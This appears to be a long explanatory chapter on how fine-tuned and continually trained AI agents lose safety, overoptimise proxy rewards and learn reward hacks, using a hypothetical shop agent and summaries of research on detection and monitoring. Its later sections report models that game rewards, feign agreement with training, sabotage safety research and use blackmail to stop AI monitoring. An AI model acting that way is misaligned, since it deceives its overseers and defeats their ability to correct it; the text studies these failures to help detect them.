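The test must also include the dangerous cases that the agent no longer meets. In Pong, the engineers can start an episode with the paddle at the edge of the forbidden zone, and in the shop, they can send in somebody who pretends to be a customer. If the shop's agent fails in 1.2% of episodes, as the Pong agent did, the engineers need to run about 250 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. They also have to keep these cases out of the training data, or the agent may learn to pass the test while losing the general skill.

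### Safety lost in harmless training

Language models can lose safe behaviour even when their new training data contains nothing harmful. Much of the evidence concerns *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on four ordinary datasets in turn, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each dataset, they tested the models with harmful requests and recorded the *attack success rate*, the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

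Qwen2.5 7B's rate was 2.1% before any fine-tuning and averaged 36.7% over the four stages. Llama 3.1 8B's rate went from 3.2% to an average of 44.2%. Both models' rates differed a lot between stages.

Bach and colleagues also measured forgetting on the tasks themselves, and the results differed from those for safety. Llama had the worst safety of the three models but no measurable task forgetting (−0.2 points). Qwen3 4B had the lowest average attack success rate, 16.6%, but forgot 18.5 points on the tasks. Most of that forgetting came in one step, when training on medical questions cut its mathematics score by 32.5 points. An operator who tested only task performance would have missed Llama's safety problem.

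Bach and colleagues found that the harmless examples with large gradients did the most damage. These tended to be questions with very short answers, which clash with the long answers that the models normally give. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on different fifths of a set of general instructions. Attacks succeeded 18.4% of the time after training on the fifth with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random fifth, and 5.8% after training on the fifth closest to the median. They suspect that large-gradient examples pull a model back towards its behaviour before safety training, and the models trained on those examples did end up closer to the original pretrained model. Capping the size of each update helped much less than leaving those examples out.

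If lack of practice is part of the cause, adding practice should help. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored its answers to harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 safety examples picked at random, and 1.19 with 150 examples of refusals spread across types of harm. All of these models were fine-tuned, so the comparison shows how much the examples helped but not how much fine-tuning had reduced safety. They also found that too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests, so a retention test for refusals needs some innocent questions too.

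### Why learning from its own answers helps a model remember

The shop's agent learns by reinforcement from its own conversations rather than by copying example answers, and the evidence on forgetting is more encouraging for reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights on one task at a time, either following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions or solving arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, which included a mathematics test and two safety tests. They compared supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model with reinforcement learning using GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

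| Model | Trained on | Drop elsewhere, supervised | Drop elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Knowledge | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO forgot less than supervised training, but not because it learned less. On arithmetic, Llama gained 60.4 points with GRPO and 25.5 with supervised training, although supervised training produced larger gains on instruction following.

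The result is surprising because standard theory suggests that reinforcement learning should lose old skills more readily than supervised fine-tuning. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy, supervised fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything that $\pi^*$ does often. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which allows a model to leave out some of what $\pi^*$ does.

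Chen and colleagues examined this with a toy model in which $\pi^*$ has two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the learner had only one hump, reinforcement learning forgot more than supervised learning, as the theory predicted. By the time the learner had learned the new task, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old hump under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under supervised learning. But when the learner had two humps, which is arguably closer to a real language model, reinforcement learning moved the second hump to the new task and left the first almost untouched. Supervised learning moved probability from the old hump to the new one, and lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old hump.

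Chen and colleagues removed features of reinforcement learning one at a time to find out which one limited forgetting. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's comparison within groups learned less but also forgot little. The remaining feature was *on-policy* data, meaning answers generated by the current version of the model. Supervised training on correct answers from the model's starting version still caused severe forgetting, but regenerating the answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of it. By this standard, the shop's nightly updates look fairly safe because they use that day's conversations. However, the experiments ran for two passes on a single task, so they provide little evidence about the hundredth nightly update.

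Reinforcement learning can still erode safety if the reward favours the opposite behaviour. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and then used GRPO to make them more helpful. Models prepared with the ordinary method lost more of their safety in this second stage than models prepared with a method designed to resist forgetting. Chen and colleagues' results seem to differ because their reward was for correct answers, which doesn't discourage refusals the way a helpfulness reward can. In the toy model, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting once the new task was far enough from anything the learner already did.

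So ordinary parcel questions may pose little risk of forgetting for the shop's agent, but the risk may be greater if customers give it fewer stars when it asks for identification.

### Does distance from the old policy predict forgetting?

KL divergence from the starting policy is related to forgetting but is a poor gauge of it. Chen and colleagues tested the link, an idea they credit to Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks across their models, methods and tasks. One Llama model reached a KL divergence of 70.6 during arithmetic training with GRPO and forgot nothing, whereas a Qwen model reached only 3.0 during supervised training on its own starting answers and lost 14 points. The shop therefore can't rely on KL divergence to decide when to run its expensive safety tests.

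Divergence from the safe model is a better gauge of lost safety when fewer other factors vary. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned five safety-trained models on school mathematics under a range of settings, and safety fell as divergence grew. In the single-dataset experiment by Bach and colleagues, the training data that moved a given model furthest from its safe version also produced the highest attack success rate. But the relationship between divergence and attack success differed between models. Qwen2.5 had an attack success rate of 5.8% at a divergence of 0.17, while Llama had 15.1% at 0.14. A divergence limit tuned on one model could therefore fail on another.

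KL divergence is also an average over whichever prompts the engineers measure it on. Suppose the agent's behaviour changes drastically with thieves, by a divergence of 5, and not at all with anyone else. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a thief, the average is 0.0005, too small to notice. A KL penalty during training has the same weakness, which may partly explain why it did so little in the four-dataset experiment. For Qwen2.5, the attack success rate was 33.5% with the penalty and 36.7% without it. For Qwen3, the rate was slightly higher with the penalty.

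Bach and colleagues measured *alignment drift* in a more direct way, using a score called VISAGE that other researchers had developed. They shifted the model's weights by various amounts in 100 random directions and recorded the attack success rate $S$ after each shift. VISAGE is the average of $100\% - S$ over the shifts that leave $S$ below 100%, and drift is the fall in this score since the start:

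$$\Delta_{\text{align}}(t) = \text{VISAGE}(\theta_0) - \text{VISAGE}(\theta_t).$$

Bach and colleagues disturb the weights because safety tends to collapse suddenly once the weights move past a certain boundary. A model near the boundary may still refuse every harmful request, but small disturbances should reveal how close it is. For Qwen2.5, the score fell from 78.5 to 65.5 after training on the examples with medium gradients, and to 48.8 after training on those with the largest. This makes drift a plausible early indicator. But Bach and colleagues compared these models after training, when the attack success rates had already risen, so this doesn't show that the score falls first. They also don't use the score during training, because running a full safety test after every disturbance takes a lot of computation.

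Instead of watching for drift, Sabbaghi and colleagues tried to make it less harmful. Their method, FRPO, trains a policy $\pi$ to do well even after later training has changed it into some other policy $Q$ within a KL distance $\rho$:

$$\max_\pi \;\min_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho} \;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r].$$

A policy that earns a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest averages 0.9, but a policy within a KL distance of 0.1 of it can fail in about 26% of cases. A second policy, whose every answer earns 0.85, has a lower average, but no policy within that distance of it does any worse, because a policy that gave any other answer would be infinitely far away. FRPO therefore favours the second policy. In practice it maximises $-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{-r/\lambda}]$, which gives extra weight to the worst answers when $\lambda$ is small.

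They tested this by taking models that scored about 73% on a mathematics test and fine-tuning them on 25,000 programming examples. The model trained with ordinary GRPO fell to 42.3% on the mathematics test, while the best FRPO model fell only to 64.5% and learned to program just as well. The size of this advantage depends on $\lambda$, because the worst of the seven settings tried reached only 44.5%. In the safety experiments, FRPO models also stayed safer than GRPO models at similar distances from their starting points, which is another reason not to judge safety by KL divergence alone.

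### Forgetting without changing a weight

An agent with fixed weights can still forget if its conversations share a prompt or a store of notes. For example, the agent will also read a rule added for late parcels when it handles an address change. *HarnessX* (2026), a paper by the Darwin Agent Team, describes a system that automatically rewrites an agent's *harness* (the prompts, tools, memory and control rules around its model). The system tests each proposed edit on the tasks the agent has already solved, and rejects the edit if any of them now fails.

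On a set of simulated telecoms-support tasks, this check failed to prevent a decline. In rounds 2 to 6, the system made five edits, each adding a reminder to the agent's instructions. The agent's compliance rate rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as later reminders began to conflict with earlier ones. In round 7, a language-model reviewer noted that all five edits were of the same type but approved a sixth because the predictions attached to the earlier edits had mostly come true and the check had recorded no regressions. Compliance then dropped to 80.7%.

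The check missed the decline because it allowed two attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if either succeeded. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ on one attempt, it passes with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. With $p = 0.9$, the agent passes 99% of the time. If a series of edits lowers $p$ to 0.6, the agent still passes 84% of the time, but customers, who get one attempt, see four times as many failures. Each edit was also judged mainly on what it broke by itself, so small losses could add up.

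The forgetting measure would have done better here, because by round 6, one round before the collapse, compliance was already 5.3 points below its best. This is a single case viewed in hindsight, and a five-point threshold might have caused many false alarms. But the reviewer's remark and the falling compliance rate were available before the damaging edit.

The telecoms agent recovered by round 9, when the system replaced the stack of reminders. Another agent had more lasting trouble with GAIA, a varied set of research questions that require tools. With one harness for all the tasks, its accuracy fell from a peak of 73.8% to 49.5% by the end of the run. When the system could keep several harnesses and send each task to the one that had done best on similar tasks, accuracy reached 87.4% and stayed there. These scores come from the same tasks that the system used to choose its edits, so accuracy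 on new tasks might be lower.

Agents that write their own notes are also sensitive to chance and to the order of their tasks. Ye and colleagues tested two published memory methods on web-browsing tasks, running each experiment three times. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more from run to run when the agent used memory. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with one of the methods. A plausible reason is that an unlucky early task can leave a bad note, which then affects later tasks.

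Task order mattered more than the benefit of memory. In the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easier tasks, the better method scored 1.5 points above the agent without memory, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.23$). In shuffled orders, the agent with memory scored 4.5 points below the one without it. Some notes recommended programming interfaces that the agent couldn't use because it could only work through a browser. Better information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss.

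Ye and colleagues compared agents with and without memory but didn't retest old tasks, so their results aren't direct evidence of forgetting. An agent may have done badly because it picked up bad advice, not because it lost a skill. But the results still matter for retention tests on agents with notes. If two identical agents can end up eight points apart by luck, a five-point difference between this month's agent and a fresh copy trained on the same work is weak evidence of forgetting. The shop would learn more by following one agent's scores on fixed cases, repeating each case several times, and then deleting the newest notes to see whether the old behaviour comes back.

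## How does reward hacking begin, and when does it show?

A skill fades when the reward rarely depends on it, whereas reward hacking grows because a trick earns extra reward and the next update makes the agent more likely to use it again. In the shop, the first weeks of training would probably bring real improvement, because an agent that finds more parcels also earns more stars. Then one night the agent happens to refund a parcel without checking the delivery record, and the customer gives it five stars. The update makes such refunds slightly more common, so the next night's conversations contain more of them to reinforce, and eventually the stars keep rising while the service gets worse.

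A small calculation shows why this can go unnoticed for so long. As with the dangerous action that training rarely penalised, let the agent use the trick with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ depends on its weights. If each use earns $b$ extra stars, the slope of the expected bonus with respect to $z$ is $bq(1-q)$. If each update moves $z$ up this slope with step size $\eta$, then

$$\frac{dq}{dt} \approx \eta\, b\, q^2(1-q)^2.$$

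Training barely reinforces a rare trick, just as it barely penalises a rare mistake. Suppose the trick starts in one conversation in 1,000 and takes 100 nights to reach 90% of them. The nights divide up like this:

| Share of conversations with the trick | Nights |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 88 |
| 1% to 10% | 9 |
| 10% to 90% | 3 |

If the shop defines onset as the first night the trick appears in 2% of conversations, onset comes on night 93, and the trick reaches half of all conversations five or six nights later. The failure can look sudden even though the same learning rule applies on all 100 nights. Real algorithms rescale their updates, and GRPO usually gives extra weight to rare successes, so the quiet phase may be shorter in practice.

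### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how proxy and true performance diverge in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion weights as the true, or "gold", scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, as proxies. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

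They did this by reinforcement learning and also by *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the weights alone, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

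Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the loss from over-optimisation, and each method has its own values. The peaks come at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and has lost its whole gain by a divergence of 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they checked it up to 60,000.

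An engineer with gold scores from early in a run could therefore try to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and forecast the peak. The proxy score alone is much less useful. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for it, and at high divergence it kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, well after the gold score had started to fall.

Ordinary noise could not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise, but the gold score would still always rise with the proxy. With equal variances, for instance, half of each proxy gain would be real. The proxy's errors must therefore have been of a worse kind, such as large overestimates of unusual answers.

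A few of their findings show the limits of KL divergence as a warning. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point, so a limit tuned on one method doesn't carry over to the other. A penalty on divergence worked only like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. The formula seems fairly general, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score.

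Better data for the reward model moves the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of them is relevant to any given prompt. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy has a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward satisfies

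$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The budget $K$ limits how selective the policy can be. The amount of data also limits it, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and give no information about any other answers. The best of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. With $N = 2pM$ and $p = 0.01$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the useful budget, $\log N$, from 5.3 to 7.6 and the ceiling on the gain by only 20%.

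To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew as $\sqrt{\log M}$, though for the smallest proxies a plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. They selected from answers a fixed model had already written, so they haven't yet shown that the rule holds when the policy is trained.

If it does, that is a problem for an agent that never stops learning. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Doubling the length of training would then raise a divergence of 5.3 to about 21, and supporting that increase would take about eight million times as many comparisons. This overstates the problem, because some of the divergence may come from changes that affect neither score, and because a shop can collect new comparisons on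 its agent's latest answers, which the theory doesn't cover. But a fixed reward model will eventually become unreliable if the agent keeps changing.

### Sudden shifts between small and large agents

The gold scores in these experiments followed smooth curves, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found sudden drops in true reward in some simulated agents. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulators (road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game) and trained agents with neural networks of different sizes. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size as the agent switched to a different strategy. They call this sudden shift a *phase transition*.

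In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other drivers a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

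Pan and colleagues concluded that such shifts come with "little prior warning", and that extrapolating a trend won't catch all of them. The proxy rewards didn't look obviously bad, since most were positively correlated with the true reward. But the sharp drops appeared between agents of different sizes, each trained from scratch. They are therefore better evidence for what happens when a shop replaces its model with a larger one than when it updates the same model every night. In an Atari experiment that varied the length of training instead, both rewards rose at first, and the true reward declined later.

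The effect of size isn't settled, because Gao and colleagues found that gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. This result may differ from the traffic result because the larger traffic agents found a new strategy, while both language models could already write the answers that the proxy overrated.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward. They gave each detector a *trusted policy*, a smaller agent with acceptable results, and measured how differently an unknown agent would act in the same situations. One detector averaged the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure based on KL divergence) over an episode. The other two used the Hellinger distance, which also compares distributions; one took its average and the other its range. The table gives the probability that the detector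 ranks a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, only some roads measured | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
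| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and nobody would know in advance which one to use. The samples were also small. The COVID task had six bad policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so reversing a single pair changes the result by more than two points. The detectors measure whether an agent acts differently from the trusted one, but an agent that has truly improved also acts differently. The tests also used finished agents, so the results don't show how early an alarm would come.

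### Planting a flaw to date the onset

To measure lead time, researchers need to know when hacking started, and in ordinary training nobody does. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting the flaw themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, trains a language model on scores from a judge, which is another language model that grades answers against a written list of criteria. The proxy reward is

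$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the ordinary judge's score, $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The feature was either certain words, a certain format, a certain kind of friendly phrase, or praise of the answer itself. The ordinary judge has biases of its own, but the researchers checked it against their own grading at 24 training steps and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

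They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, one of detailed instructions and one of health questions. They defined onset by two signals. The *reward gap* $G(t)$ is the average difference between the biased and unbiased scores at step $t$. The *shortcut prevalence* $M(t)$ is the percentage of top-scoring answers (0.99 or more on the proxy) that contain the planted feature according to a fixed pattern-matching rule. Onset is the first step at which both signals, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds:

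$$\min\{t : \tilde G(t) \ge \Delta_{\text{gap}} \ \text{and}\ \tilde M(t) \ge M_{\text{pct}}\}.$$

Because any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, Wang and colleagues used all 12 combinations of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most frequent result as the onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

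Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and bias. The last column of this table is explained below.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
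| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The model never exploited the bias in the other two combinations, friendly tone on instructions and format on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced those features too rarely to discover the bonus, and that longer training might have changed this.

The definition sets onset rather late. The two scores differ only by the bonus, so $G(t)$ equals $\alpha$ times the share of answers that earn it. Even at the lowest threshold, 0.08, 16% of answers already earn the bonus. A team that wants to act at 2% would need an alarm well before this onset. The choice of signal also matters. In the format run, a separate count with different smoothing showed the planted format at 20% prevalence by step 171, 130 steps before the official onset.

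After onset, the proxy kept climbing while the unbiased score levelled off or fell. The damage was sometimes severe. Training on the unbiased reward raised the model's score on a health test from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On the instruction tasks, the self-praise model's score on a related test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat ability, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5, so a retention test built from general chat questions would have missed the decline.

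### Why some flaws surface sooner and spread faster

Wang and colleagues attribute the sevenfold difference in onsets to how often the planted feature accompanies good answers. GRPO reinforces whole answers, so if good health answers tend to end with a friendly phrase, training for quality also makes the phrase more common, and the model collects the bonus more often without searching for it. If good answers tend to lack the feature, training for quality makes it less common.

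They measured this over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Let $g$ be the share of good answers (those with an unbiased score above 0.5) that contain the feature, and $h$ the share of all other answers that contain it. The *odds ratio* is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{g\,(1-h)}{h\,(1-g)}.$$

A value of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad answers. Self-praise on instructions has a value of 0.53, so if it appeared in 10% of bad answers, it would appear in about 5.6% of good ones.

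Across the six runs, lower odds ratios mostly went with later onsets (the rank correlation is −0.83). But six runs of one small model are weak evidence, and further runs weaken it. When Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the setting with the lower odds ratio had the earlier onset both times, although they reported that the pattern held. With a bonus of 0.3, the word bias on health questions had an odds ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, while the format bias on instructions had an odds ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316. How common a feature is at the start could matter just as much as the odds ratio, as the calculation for the shop suggests and as Wang and colleagues propose for the two runs without hacking. The repeats also show that a bigger bonus brings the onset forward. For the word bias on health questions, it moved from step 133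 to 91 to 70 as the bonus grew.

Once the model had found a bias, how fast the feature spread depended on how hard it was to produce. In five runs, its prevalence rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of onset. The format bias was the exception. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the words, the tone and the self-praise in 95% to 100% of 300 attempts, but the format in only 66%.

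The format seems to have spread slowly because the model had to learn a skill. Its prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. If the spread had been slow because failed attempts earn no bonus, which makes trying less rewarding, a larger bonus should have sped it up. The word bias on health questions, by contrast, went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

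So the shop would get the least warning of tricks that its agent can already perform and that look like good service, such as a warm apology or an easy refund. If it has a list of suspected tricks and a few hundred properly graded conversations, it could calculate each trick's odds ratio in the first weeks and watch the tricks with the highest ratios most closely, though that wouldn't help with a trick nobody has thought of.

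### Finding the onset in the logs

Wang and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't need the list. This language-model agent reads training logs containing the step number, the prompt, the model's answer, the grading criteria and the proxy score. It has no access to the unbiased score or the bonus. It can sample answers from any step, count patterns, run its own analysis code and keep a record of its hypotheses. In the successful cases they describe in detail, it compared early and late answers, found a feature that had become common, and narrowed down the step at which the feature's frequency began to rise sharply.

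The best version, which used Qwen3.5-plus, named a step for each of the six runs and was off by 120 steps in total. Of these, 82 came from the gradual format run, where its answer still fell within the range of plausible onsets. A general coding agent using the same model was off by 198 steps, and the coding agents based on Claude models were off by 269 to 420.

The researchers compared these with fixed monitors that read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time. The monitors missed three of the six runs, all on health questions, and giving them the proxy score didn't help. But they had much less evidence, using about 100,000 tokens (word fragments that language models process) per run, compared with 1.7 million for the best detector. They also judged each step by itself, and a friendly closing phrase looks suspicious only when it ends nearly every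 answer.

The detector worked on complete runs, so none of these results count as early warning. Wang and colleagues describe the evaluation as "offline retrospective detection". For the self-praise bias on health questions, the detector placed the onset at step 454, and the onset was at 460. Those six steps aren't lead time, because the detector used answers from long after step 460. When the researchers restricted the number of tool calls, the detector often placed the onset near the end of the run, where the trick was obvious.

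All six runs also contained hacking. Wang and colleagues had two runs without hacking but left them out of this test, so the false alarm rate is unknown. A fairer test for the shop would give the detector only the log up to the current step, repeat this as training continues, and include many runs without hacking. The original test cost about five cents per run, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle.

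### A search agent that collapsed at step 1302

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an agent whose reward had an unintended flaw. The agent answered questions by searching for information. Its reward was a weighted sum of a correctness score and a *grounding* score (whether the words of the answer appeared in the passages it had found), minus penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed requests. The grounding score and the penalties applied whether or not the answer was right, so the agent could increase its reward by improving its grounding and avoiding penalties while still answering incorrectly.

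Verma dates the split between behavioural scores and accuracy to about step 1302, when the scores were still climbing and accuracy was falling. But in the book's own timeline, accuracy had already fallen by step 1000. On questions kept out of training, the agent gave exactly the right answer about 26.8% of the time at step 500 and 19.9% at step 1000. By then the training reward had risen to about 0.50, and grounding was around 88%. The run collapsed at step 1302, when answers grew so long that the system cut them off. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1416, which suggested that the reward was the cause.

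An engineer who compared the two held-out results at step 1000 would have had about 300 steps to act before the collapse. But the comparison would have caught the hacking late, because accuracy had already fallen by seven points. It also required questions with known answers, which the shop mostly lacks. Verma then changed the reward so that the behavioural terms shrink to zero when the answer is wrong, and reports that the hacking stopped. This evidence comes from one practitioner's account of one agent.

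### Hacking and wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking may do more harm than a few unnecessary refunds, which a shop might tolerate. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can lead to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. According to the summary of their work in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and feign agreement with their training.

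Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They made the automatic tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted in the instructions at ways to pass anyway. They trained the model with GRPO for only 24 steps and repeated the training five times. They then tested it with simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and with two office scenarios, one where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring AI and one where it could frame a colleague to gain influence. The misalignment score averages ten measures from these tests.

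By the end, the runs that had learned to hack did so almost 100% of the time. Their misalignment scores rose as the hacking took hold and ended between 0.25 and 0.36, while runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. The wider misbehaviour therefore began before the hacking was well established. If the same happened in a deployed agent, a team that let a known hack continue for a few weeks before fixing the reward might have other misbehaviour to fix as well.

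The experiment used impossible tests and hints to induce hacking, so an agent that stumbles on a minor flaw while doing mostly honest work may be affected much less. The misbehaviour took place in invented scenarios, and another language model graded it. How the model understands hacking during training also seems to matter. When Jose and Stastny added an instruction saying that hacking was acceptable in this case (*inoculation prompting*), the model still learned to hack but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, but in a replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. A hack rate therefore doesn't measure how far the damage extends, and a team would have to test for wider misbehaviour separately.

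Asking the model about reward hacking is a poor substitute for such tests. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model described hacking as compatible with good behaviour, even in debates and under adversarial instructions. It then learned to hack faster, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps, and ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than any of the five runs without the documents.

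## Which other harms can grow while the reward stays high?

The shop loses money when the agent pays refunds it shouldn't, so somebody will eventually notice them in the accounts. Harm to anyone else is easier to miss. The courier's drivers may lose their bonuses, an anxious customer may hear only what pleases her, and people who disliked the agent may shop elsewhere and stop rating it. None of these harms has to lower the average rating, and the last two can raise it.

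### Damage outside the reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase of water that is in its way. Adding a penalty for broken vases would not protect the walls, electrical sockets and many other things in the room. A reward that depends only on the box gives the robot no reason to avoid damaging them, even when avoiding it would take almost no extra effort. Amodei and colleagues expect such side effects to be bad on average, because the world may already reflect what people want and disruption tends to move it away from that.

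One remedy is to penalise change in general. An *impact measure* is a number for how far the world has moved from a *baseline*, a state chosen for comparison. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract it from the reward at every step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $d$ is the deviation of the actual state $s$ from the baseline state $s'$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Their preferred measure of deviation, *relative reachability*, depends on which states the agent could still bring about. A version that counts gains as well as losses is

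$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \bigl|R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\bigr|,$$

where $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ and 0 if it can't.

In a simple example, a warehouse robot stands beside a conveyor belt that carries one parcel. The parcel can be on the belt, on a shelf or gone. The robot can move it between the belt and the shelf but can't bring it back once it is gone. All three states are therefore reachable from the belt and from the shelf, but once the parcel is gone, "gone" is the only reachable state. The deviation is 2/3 between "gone" and either of the other states, and zero between belt and shelf.

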